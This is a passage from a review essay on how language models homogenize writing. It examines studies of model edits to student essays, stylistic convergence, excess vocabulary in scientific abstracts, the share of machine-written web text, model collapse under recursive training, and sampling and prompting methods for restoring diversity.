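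On a map of the essays' embeddings, the students' own revisions moved the essays short distances in varied directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into an area with none of the students' essays. The models also replaced more words. The researchers measured the change in word frequencies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. It was typically 0.2 to 0.3 between the students' drafts and their own revisions. For Claude, it averaged 0.48 after a general revision and 0.57 after a supposedly minimal one. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, so much of the first-person writing disappeared.

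The models moved the essays in a common direction even when asked to revise only for grammar, but the changes were much smaller. Without the expert's comments, GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.051 when it revised grammar, 0.240 when it rewrote them at a similar length and 0.361 when it expanded them. Measured with a second embedding model, adding the comments roughly tripled its grammar-only changes, from 0.013 to 0.042. The expert had commented on claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model given these comments and asked to fix the grammar had conflicting instructions. Some of its changes may have been ones the expert wanted.

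One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Asked to revise the grammar, Claude reversed the first claim, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits." It dropped the "perhaps" but kept the conclusion, which the student's reason now contradicts.

Another student supported the cars after listing four objections, including that they would take profits from other industries. GPT-5 mini's general revision kept the student's support but replaced the objections with a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation, so readers could no longer tell that the student had thought about other industries.

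Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed a writer's conclusion and pushed the essays towards support for self-driving cars. Critics worry about these losses, but the researchers gave only examples and did not count how often they occurred.

Each model edited a draft only once. Because the changes mostly go in the same direction, repeated editing might move an essay further that way, or the essay might stop changing once it read like the model's own prose. The theoretical bound on editing implies only that later rounds can't recover an objection that an earlier round removed, except by guessing it.

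### Fewer traces of the writer

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found, more reassuringly, that models preserve a text's core content while making its style more uniform. Their three studies covered more than 880,000 texts and appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026.

In their rewriting experiment, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer-science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release. They gave each text a complexity score based on the variety of its vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words, then measured how much the scores varied from text to text. The main results cover two prompts, one asking the model to rephrase the text and the other asking it to improve the grammar. Variance fell significantly in 10 of the 12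 combinations of model, prompt and source.

The paper's abstract reports reductions in variance of 21% to 50%, although one significant reduction in the detailed results is only about 18%. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so halving it shrinks the typical distance by only about 29%. Variance rose by 23% in one combination, where Llama improved the grammar of abstracts, but this could be due to chance.

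In the second study, researchers collected texts by people whose traits they knew from other sources, such as personality questionnaires. They trained programs to infer the traits from the original texts, then ran the same programs on rewritten versions. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of people in a category that a program finds with how often it is right when it places someone there. The last column compares the drop in F1 after rewriting with the program's original advantage over guessing.

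| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The programs' errors were also systematic. After the texts were rewritten, the programs more often misclassified Republicans as Democrats and authors in general as older than they were. A reader who relied on the same clues would therefore get a wrong impression of the writer.

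The programs had learned only from original texts, so they may have missed clues that survived in another form. The third study avoids this problem by measuring the links between particular words and traits again in the rewritten texts. Some links held, such as the correlation between neuroticism and words for negative emotions, which was 0.190 before rewriting and 0.199 after. Others weakened, such as the difference between men and women in the use of those words, which shrank from 0.25 standard deviations to 0.09. But Sourati and colleagues also count a link as lost if it stops being statistically significant, even if it has barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns, for example, fell only from 0.064 to 0.055.

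They also looked for this trend outside the laboratory, in about 778,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts from 2018 onwards. After ChatGPT's launch, the variance of complexity declined over time in all three. Scimex's press summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), describes a sharp drop at the launch, but only the news articles showed a significant one. The abstracts were already becoming more uniform before the launch.

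The estimated share of machine-written text helped predict later variance for the stories and the abstracts, but not for the news. The estimates come from Binoculars, a detector that did no better than chance in one of the comparisons described earlier. The prediction for the stories used the previous 20 months of data from a series of only 83 months, so it is weak evidence that models caused the decline.

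### Did the meaning change?

Sourati and colleagues conclude that models keep the meaning of a text, while Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models alter it. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the two groups tested this.

The main evidence that the rewritten texts kept their meaning is embedding similarity, which was above 0.95 for 87% of them. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs of Reddit texts and rated their similarity of content at 2.97 out of 3 on average. A score of 0.95 is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI's embeddings can give high scores to loosely related texts. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, also used OpenAI's embeddings and found an average similarity of 0.83 between people's stories and machine-written plot ideas on the same topic that the writers had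 never seen.

A score for a whole text can also miss a small change that matters. When Claude swapped the benefits and drawbacks of self-driving cars, it changed only a few words of the essay. Conversely, an embedding can shift because a model has removed the pronouns and made the tone more formal, even if every claim is still there.

The two teams also used different baselines. One compared each rewritten text with its original, while the other compared the model's changes with those a person made to the same draft. By the second standard, an editor goes too far by changing more than the writer would have.

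Finally, the two experiments gave the models different tasks. Sourati and colleagues asked for rephrasing and polishing, sometimes with an instruction to preserve the meaning. The student essays changed most when the models had to complete or expand them. They changed little under grammar correction without comments, the task closest to those Sourati and colleagues used. The two experiments' measurements therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. Models asked for light corrections usually keep a text's subject and main claims, but they can still damage a particular point.

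What counts as meaning also depends on the kind of text. To illustrate different prompts, Sourati and colleagues use a passage in which a captive struggles against leather straps and can still twist from side to side. In the academic version, "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained". This keeps the fact, but most readers of the story would say that something was lost.

Researchers could test whether valuable content survives editing by listing the claims and details in each draft, having the writers mark the ones that matter most to them, and looking for each one in the edited version. Neither team did this, but the 2021 essays would allow part of it, since the students' own revisions show which points they chose to keep.

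### When people decide how much to delegate

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 55 who could use GPT-4o mini as they liked, and the other 45 worked without a model. Twenty-eight of the 55 used it lightly, for example to look for arguments or get feedback, or had it write nothing. Their essays resembled those of the group without a model. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

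Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each essay argued for the idea, argued against it or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than in the group without a model, so if 40 in 100 essays were neutral in that group, about 68 in 100 would be among the heavy users. The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the people who had worked alone did, but they were about as satisfied with them.

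The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants decided how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion might both use the model heavily and write a neutral essay. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. If the light users were neutral as often as the people without access, the increase for the whole group would be about 34%, half the reported figure. The questionnaire before the task did not ask what participants thought about money and happiness, so their essays cannot be compared with their earlier opinions.

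Peer reviews have professional consequences. Pangram's software classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as machine-generated, although the conference forbids such reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues took about 9,000 papers that had one review classified as human-written and one as machine-generated, and had GPT-4o identify the three main strengths and weaknesses in each review. The table shows how often some of these strengths and weaknesses came up.

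| Point in the review | Human reviews | Machine reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Novelty, as a strength | 17% | 16% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 2% | 4% |
| Doubts that results apply more widely | 11% | 18% |
| Scalability, as a weakness | 3% | 7% |

The machine reviews also had higher scores, 4.43 compared with 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference is 0.30 points, not the full point stated in the abstract.

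Both reviews are of the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain the pattern, though differences between reviewers could. A reviewer who lets a model write the review may be more lenient or more hurried than one who doesn't, and nobody knows what either would have written without a model. Still, a model that easily parses a dense paper may rarely describe it as unclear, and it is useful for authors to know that a human reviewer had difficulty following their argument.

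### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser tested what happens when a model supplies only the starting idea. They asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group had no help, another could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. The writers could not copy and paste the ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories, at first without knowing which writers had been offered help.

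Stories in the one-idea group scored 5.4% higher for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness (how suitable and publishable the story was) than stories written without help. With up to five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%.

Before the task, the writers had taken a short creativity test in which they listed ten words as different from one another as possible. People with low scores gained the most, and with five ideas their stories were as good as those of the high scorers. The high scorers gained almost nothing, so the ideas raised the average but did not produce better stories than creative people already wrote alone.

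The stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale, the similarity between a story and the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. These increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range of the unaided stories' scores. The stories in both assisted groups were also about 4 points closer to the model's ideas than the unaided stories, so the increase in similarity came at least partly from what the writers took from the model.

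Stories can be rated more novel even as they become more alike, because the raters judged them one at a time. Suppose ten people write stories with ten different plots, and readers give each one 5 out of 9. With a model's help, eight of them switch to the same clever plot, which readers give a 7. The average rises to 6.6, and someone who reads a single story will probably enjoy it more, but someone who reads all ten will find only three plots. The entropy of the plot falls from 3.32 bits to 0.92. In the experiment, each rater saw at most six stories, spread over the three settings, so they had little chance to notice repetition.

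Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using the model, whatever the others do, but people who read many stories find them more alike. The actual increase in similarity was far smaller than in this example. The increase also depends on a fixed prompt that asked GPT-4 only for a story about the setting. Writers who could describe their own interests to the model might have received more varied ideas.

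### Suggestions while writing

In an earlier experiment, the model supplied sentences as well as ideas. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 experienced writers to write 300 short essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote three essays, one alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. When the writer pressed a key, the model suggested five continuations.

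The writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from each model, and the models supplied about a third of the text. Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. This result agrees with the comparisons of models before and after post-training, and shows that the loss of variety can carry over into text that people help to write.

Padmakumar and He had a model summarise each essay as a list of key points, then grouped points with similar wording. At one setting, 94.1% of the key points were distinct when people wrote alone, 92.7% with GPT-3 and 87.7% with InstructGPT. With about seven points per essay, that is roughly 40 fewer distinct points in 100 essays written with InstructGPT than in 100 written alone. This method comes closer to counting ideas than an embedding does, but it can still count one idea worded two ways as two ideas.

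Keystroke records showed who had written each part. The phrases people wrote themselves were equally varied with or without a model, and the extra repetition came from InstructGPT's text. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, people wrote every sentence, but their stories still moved towards the model's ideas. The results probably differ because Doshi and Hauser's writers saw a plot before they began, while Padmakumar and He's writers had already started their essays when they asked for a suggestion.

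The direction of the change also matters, since a shared style may be closer to some writers than to others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and then write to a boss to ask for leave. Some people in each group, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o whenever they paused, much like autocomplete in an email program.

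The suggestions saved Americans more effort than they saved Indians, and made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. Some of the change was in content, such as which foods people named. Indians who did write about their own food and festivals tended to describe them as a Western outsider might. A description for outsiders can be longer and more explicit than one for people who know the festival, so this loss might not show up in measures of length or vocabulary.

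### The average effect

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI and people working alone. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average increase in similarity of 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of the works made with AI resemble the others in their group more than the average unaided work resembles the others in its own. The researchers call the effect small and found no sign that selective publication explains it.

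The effect was stronger when people had to solve a defined problem than in very open tasks. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives improving public transport as an example of a defined problem and finding creative uses for a paperclip as an example of a very open task. A defined problem has fewer reasonable answers, so people who consult the same model may be more likely to settle on the same one. The analysis found no clear differences among the open tasks, writing and visual art.

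In a few of the studies, people did a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their answers remained more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat this as preliminary. If it holds up, it would mean that a model can narrow people's own ideas as well as add repetitive text. Padmakumar and He did not find this narrowing within a single session.

A higher similarity score does not show which ideas went missing. Suppose 100 people working alone think of 40 ways to improve a bus service, and 100 people using a model think of 30. The ten missing ideas may all be unworkable, or one of them may be the best of the 40. To find out, judges would have to rate the ideas that only the unaided group had.

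## Observation of public text, and of models trained on machine text

Researchers studying published text, unlike those running an experiment, usually don't know who used a model, so they look for traces of model use, such as words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

### Excess words in biomedical abstracts

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed a method for estimating a pandemic's death toll, which compares actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Using 15.1 million English PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024, they calculated the share that contained each word each year. They then extended the 2021–2022 trend in a straight line to 2024 and compared the result with the actual share.

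"Delves" was 28 times as common as expected, and "potential" appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts. By the study's threshold, 454 words were in excess in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, during the COVID pandemic. Nearly all the pandemic words concerned subject matter, such as "remdesivir", while nearly all the 2024 words were stylistic, and most were verbs. New research topics mainly bring in new nouns, so they are a poor explanation for a sudden rise in verbs such as "underscores" and "showcasing".

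If models caused the whole excess for "potential", they must have processed at least 5.2% of the abstracts. Combining words raises this minimum to 13.4% for a set of ten common style words and 13.6% for a separate set of 291 rarer ones, so Kobak and colleagues put it at 13.5%. The true share could be much higher, because a model can edit an abstract without using any of these words.

The follow-up by Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, corrects for another source of underestimation, which is that models presumably also edited some abstracts that would have contained the counted word anyway. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with an expected 33%. The extra 17 percentage points can come only from the 67% of abstracts that would not otherwise have contained the word, so models processed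 at least 17/67, or 25%, of the abstracts. With many words and full papers instead of abstracts, the estimate for that month is 89%. This means that a model probably helped with some part of these papers, not that it wrote them entirely. In random passages of 255 words, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

These figures assume that, without models, word use would have followed the trend of 2018 to 2022 for three more years. A small error in that projection can change the estimate a lot when most papers would have contained a marker word anyway. For example, if 98% of papers contain one and the expected share is 90%, the estimate is 80%. If the expected share should be 94%, the estimate drops to 67%.

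### News in 34 languages

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, identified the words a model overuses before looking for them in public text. GPT-4.1 mini completed up to 100,000 news sentences per language from their first halves, all taken from 2020 and 2021. Juzek then compared 12-word stretches of the model's completions with the human ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's completions and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

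For each language, Juzek tracked how often published news used the 20 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that a language model most overused. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while comparison words that the model and people used equally often fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more common in 26 languages, including German (up 70.8%) and English (up 25.5%), and less common in eight, including Persian (down 33.2%). All 34 changes were statistically significant, including the falls, so significance in a collection of billions of words does little to show that models were the cause.

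The collection consists of shuffled sentences with no record of who published them, so a change in the mix of news sites between the two periods cannot be ruled out. Ordinary language change may also have contributed. In the ten languages with data back to 2012, some favoured words were already slowly becoming more common, and they rose faster after 2022. Juzek suggests that models amplify existing fashions rather than invent them.

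### Favoured words and lost ideas

People can also pick up a model's vocabulary without using the model to write. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", are entering spontaneous speech. Other people avoid these words because they have become known as signs of machine writing. Kobak and colleagues can't separate the effects of machine editing and imitation on published writing, though they expect the effect of imitation to be much smaller and slower. Either way, the rise in these words is good evidence that models have influenced published writing.

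A rise in excess words is not evidence that ideas have disappeared. If a model added "crucial" to 100 abstracts that each report a different finding, the excess-word method would detect a large change, although every finding would still be there. If the model instead deleted the main finding from ten of the abstracts and left their style alone, the method would detect no change.

The variety of words has not clearly fallen either. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared about 30,000 English news articles from 2018 with a similar number from 2024. The share of words that were on Kobak and colleagues' list rose from 0.23% to 0.35%. Of three measures of vocabulary variety within each article, two barely changed and one rose. These measures would not detect a loss of variety between articles.

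Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues studied millions of abstracts of arXiv preprints in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026). Since 2023, the total vocabulary has grown faster, and the list of most common words has changed more from year to year. But months with more papers will also contain more distinct words, and the boom in research on language models could have changed the list. By contrast, Sourati and colleagues found that complexity, by their measure, became more uniform over time.

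Embeddings come closer to measuring ideas. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. In months with more machine text, the pages tended to be more alike in meaning, with a correlation of 0.47. Machine-written or machine-assisted pages had an average similarity to one another of 0.070, compared with 0.053 among the other pages. Both figures are low because random web pages have little in common. People may use models mostly for certain kinds of page, such as product descriptions, which would make the pages written with models more alike even if no writer had given up an idea.

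Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between machine text and either uniform style or factual errors, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed believed individual styles were disappearing. The correlation for style was 0.24, in the direction the public expected, and with only 33 monthly samples they could easily have missed a modest effect.

### How much of the web is machine-made

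Estimates differ partly because some cover only new pages and others cover everything online, including pages written long before ChatGPT. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers new English articles and averages the results of three commercial detectors. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, uses an open version of Pangram's detector on English pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same detector, and a second one for English, on 5.1 million pages in all languages. It also corrects for the detectors' estimated errors.

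| Source | Pages covered | Date | Machine-written or edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | First half of 2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% (mostly machine-written) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT | July 2026 | Over a third |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
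| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English | August 2026 | 33% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |

A reasonable current estimate is that between a third and a half of new English text is machine-written. Graphite's figure has been flat since early 2025, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share of all pages has been rising faster since then, by 8.1 percentage points a year.

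The two estimates for all English pages, 10% and 33%, are hard to reconcile. In samples from before ChatGPT, the Pew researchers' detector flagged about 1% of pages, presumably by mistake. If models had written or edited a third of the pages in 2026, the detector would have had to miss about 70% of those pages to flag only 10% overall. The two teams may have set different thresholds for how much editing by a model makes a page count.

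All these figures are based on pages, regardless of how many people read them. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites contain machine text, compared with 11.6% on the most-linked ones. A program that collects web pages for training can therefore take in a higher proportion of machine text than a person who mostly reads well-known sites.

### How rare events vanish

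Developers train new models largely on web text, so the output of earlier models becomes part of the input of later ones. In a simple version of this loop, a rare ending can disappear by chance. Suppose that in one in a thousand stories about the woman and her letter, she eats it. If a model that has learned this probability writes 1,000 stories, the chance that none of them has this ending is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

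Suppose the next model learns only from those 1,000 stories, by counting how often each ending occurs. If the ending where someone eats the letter appears twice, its probability doubles. If it doesn't appear, its probability drops to zero. The average outcome is still one in a thousand, but no later model can recover an ending whose probability has reached zero.

| Generations of models | Chance that the ending has vanished |
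|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

If there were 100 such endings, about 16 would remain after ten generations. On average, the survivors would still account for a tenth of all stories, but each would be about six times as common as before. This is the same kind of random drift that Wang and colleagues described in reinforcement learning. With 10,000 stories per generation, the original ending would almost certainly survive the first round, but an ending with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have a 37% chance of vanishing.

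Real models do more than count, and can give some probability to an ending they have never seen, but they also make other mistakes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up over generations: a limited sample, a network that can't represent the true distribution exactly, and imperfect training. LeBrun and colleagues in effect ran one generation of this process when they trained new models on GPT-2's output and found that the models underestimated the probability of its rare sentences.

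Shumailov and colleagues published the first widely known result on repeatedly training models on model output, as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2024. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites their work among the evidence that such training can erode a distribution's tails (its rare events) and its diversity, an effect researchers call model collapse. For data that follow a bell curve, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable if each generation's output completely replaces the real data.

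### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers can avoid collapse if they keep the original human text in the training set and add each generation's output to it.

In the letter example, suppose the original collection has 1,000 human stories, and the woman eats the letter in one of them. Each model now learns from everything collected so far and adds 1,000 stories of its own. The ending can't vanish, because the human story stays in the collection. Chance errors also matter less as the collection grows. The first machine batch makes up half of the collection, so an error in it shifts the ending's overall frequency half as much as it would if the batch had replaced the human stories. The next batch makes up a third, and the one after that a quarter. Variance depends on the square of these fractions, so the batches add 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on of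 the variance that one full replacement would add. The total stays below 65% of that variance, however many generations follow.

But accumulation can't restore an ending that was missing from the human stories. After nine batches, the collection has 10,000 stories but no more information about human storytelling than the first 1,000 contained. The data processing inequality implies this, as it did for letters written from a prompt. A model trained on 10,000 human stories would probably do better.

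Whether accumulation prevents collapse therefore depends partly on the definition of collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes the common fear as a decline with each round of training until the model is useless, but for its own analysis defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. In the letter example, accumulation prevents the endless decline, but the model may still collapse by the second definition.

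According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Barzilai and Shamir showed in 2025 that accumulation avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions. Stability also depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the training set grows. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. Yet *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies a type of model often used for images, shows a case in which the distribution gradually spread out despite 10% fresh real data per round. These results are compatible, since a little real data may keep the error from growing forever without keeping it small.

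Another approach is to check machine text before training on it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) proposes having a strong model label each new batch of examples, then training a fresh copy of the same base model on all the verified data so far. *SynthSentry* (2026) objects that such remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model produced the text, or has reliable labels. Developers who collect pages from the public web often have none of these, but they can keep archives from before ChatGPT. Dolezal and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether many different models learning from one another's output suffer the same damage as a model learning from its own.

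### Loss across generations and within one model

Model collapse differs from the diversity collapse that Karouzos and colleagues measured in post-training. Post-training can narrow a model's output even if the model never trains on machine text from the web. More samples would keep rare endings from being lost by chance, but they wouldn't change what judges prefer.

The two can still combine, because much of the machine text online presumably comes from post-trained assistants. Suppose people finish the letter sentence with "fire" 20% of the time, and each new model learns perfectly from the previous one's output but writes at a temperature of 0.5. The share of "fire" falls to 11% in the first model's text, 2.2% in the second's and 0.06% in the third's, even with unlimited data. Chance alone would almost never remove a word that common from a sample of 1,000.

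Published writing has not necessarily become less varied along with the models. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared New York Times articles with the output of two generations of models. The newer, instruction-tuned models used less varied grammar and, especially, less varied vocabulary than the older ones, which were not instruction-tuned. The newspaper's articles had changed little.

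## Attempts to restore variety, and what they show about the causes

Researchers have tried to restore variety by changing the sampling method, the prompt, and the rewards and examples used in training. Each remedy partly tests an explanation for the loss. For example, if cautious sampling were to blame, a higher temperature should restore variety without making the text worse. But a remedy can also work without addressing the cause. Asking a model for ten names instead of one produces more variety, whatever narrowed its output.

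### Higher temperatures and min-p

Higher temperatures make text less predictable, but they usually lower its quality. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* tested temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1 and found that raising the temperature of ordinary fine-tuned models lowered the judged quality of their stories and, beyond a certain point, stopped adding variety. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that changes to sampling and prompts were not enough to restore variety in book reviews and computer programs, and suggests that post-training may be the cause.

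Min-p is a filter meant to make high temperatures usable. It removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's probability, so the cutoff is high when one token is very likely and low when probability is spread across many. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues introduced it in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) and reported that it improved quality and diversity.

Suppose a model gives "envelope" a probability of 90% and "drawer" 5%, and the cutoff is a tenth of the highest probability. The cutoff is then 9%, so only "envelope" remains. If the program first raises the temperature to 2, the probability of "envelope" might fall to 59% and the cutoff to 5.9%. The program then keeps "drawer", now at 14%, but it also keeps any ungrammatical word above the cutoff.

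Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence for min-p. In the original experiment, people scored texts made with min-p, nucleus sampling and plain sampling at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. The first versions of the min-p paper left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the data. Schaeffer and colleagues made 12 comparisons, testing min-p against each of the other two methods on quality and diversity at each temperature. Min-p was significantly better in five, but after a correction for the number of tests, only its advantage in quality over plain sampling at a temperature of 3 remained significant.

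Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study, in which min-p beat the other methods only at settings where it scored lower than it did at others. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran nine models on school mathematics problems at 31 temperatures. When they tried the same number of settings for each method, min-p did about as well as the others. Min-p may make a very high temperature less harmful, but a user who wants good and varied text would do better to lower the temperature.

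These results are evidence against sampling as the main cause in post-trained models. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* argues on theoretical grounds that sampling rules based only on token probabilities can't reliably prevent collapse, because the model's internal state has become confined to a narrow region.

### Asking for several answers

If post-training leaves a model able to write varied answers but makes it favour one of them, a different prompt might bring out the others. Zhang and colleagues, who blame typicality bias for the narrowing, proposed verbalized sampling. The prompt asks for, say, five stories about a bear, each with a numerical probability, and tells the model to sample at random from the full distribution. The model writes all five in one reply. A program can then pick one at random, weighting them equally or by their stated probabilities.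 A user who wants stranger stories can ask only for those with probabilities below 0.10.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a narrowed model gives the most typical reply to any request, which is a stock joke when asked for one joke but a varied set when asked for a distribution of jokes. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution of US states, the probabilities it stated were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of pretraining text. Direct requests kept returning states such as California and Texas. The stated probabilities are part of the generated text and need not match those the model uses to pick tokens.

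They also asked for stories that begin "Without a goodbye". In the examples they print, direct requests produced three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story was about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, and another about the last star going out.

The method produced poems, stories and jokes that were 1.6 to 2.1 times as semantically diverse as those from direct requests. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

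| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list achieved 93% of the improvement. For stories, it achieved almost none.

To test whether the variety survives post-training, Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tülu 3 write poems. The base model's poems had a diversity score of 45.4%. After preference training, poems requested directly scored 10.8%, while those produced with verbalized sampling scored about 30%, two-thirds of the base model's score. A different prompt could therefore still recover much of the lost variety.

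This does not mean that the prompt recovers the base model's distribution, because a model that writes five poems in one reply can use the earlier ones to avoid repeating itself. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* tested prompts that asked for several different stories in one conversation. These prompts raised diversity, but the post-trained models were still much less diverse than their base versions.

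Random choices can also come from outside the model. In an example from *SimpleStrat* (Wong, Orlovskiy and colleagues, 2024), a model playing rock-paper-scissors chose rock 99 times in 100. SimpleStrat uses stratified sampling, which divides the possible answers into groups, picks a group at random, then draws an answer from it. On questions with many correct answers, it found up to five times as many of them. In creative writing, its texts at a temperature of 0 were about as different from one another as at a temperature of 1. The model could evidently write the less common answers once a group had been picked for it.

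### Do the probabilities help?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared verbalized sampling with a simpler request to list all possible answers. They measured coverage, which is the total quality of the different answers as a percentage of the highest total possible. For simple questions such as "name a day of the week", this is the share of all correct answers that the model gave. They put the instruction either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation.

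| Model and place of the instruction | Simple questions, list | Simple questions, with probabilities | Open-ended requests, list | Open-ended requests, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, user's message | 88.6% | 89.8% | 26.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama 8B, system prompt | 72.0% | 79.2% | 24.6% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 89.8% | 84.3% | 24.8% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 68.1% | 68.6% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

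Each simple question had 50 answers, and each open-ended request had 200. Asking for probabilities helped a little when the instruction was in the system prompt, as in the original method. But for open-ended requests, both models did best when the user's message asked for a plain list. So in these tests, most of the benefit came from asking for many answers rather than for probabilities.

Liu and colleagues asked for all possible answers instead of five, so their comparison is not an exact repeat of the original experiment. Neither model is recent, and Zhang and colleagues had found that more capable models gained more from their method. That finding does not easily explain why the probabilities hurt GPT-4o more than the much smaller Llama model.

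Asking for a list increases variety but lowers quality. For a randomly chosen model, asking for all the answers at once instead of one at a time raised the number of different answers in 50 from 13.7 to 27.8, but lowered the average quality from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10. On another set of prompts, the answers were also about two-thirds shorter. Later answers in a list were worse than earlier ones, so asking for a single answer is better when only one good answer is needed.

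Other models can supply some of the missing answers. The best of the 18 open models that Liu and colleagues tested had a coverage of 23.8% on real user requests. Choosing the best model for each request would have raised this to 33.0%, though part of that gain is luck, because it comes from picking the highest of 18 noisy scores. A program trained to predict the best model for each request reached 26.3%.

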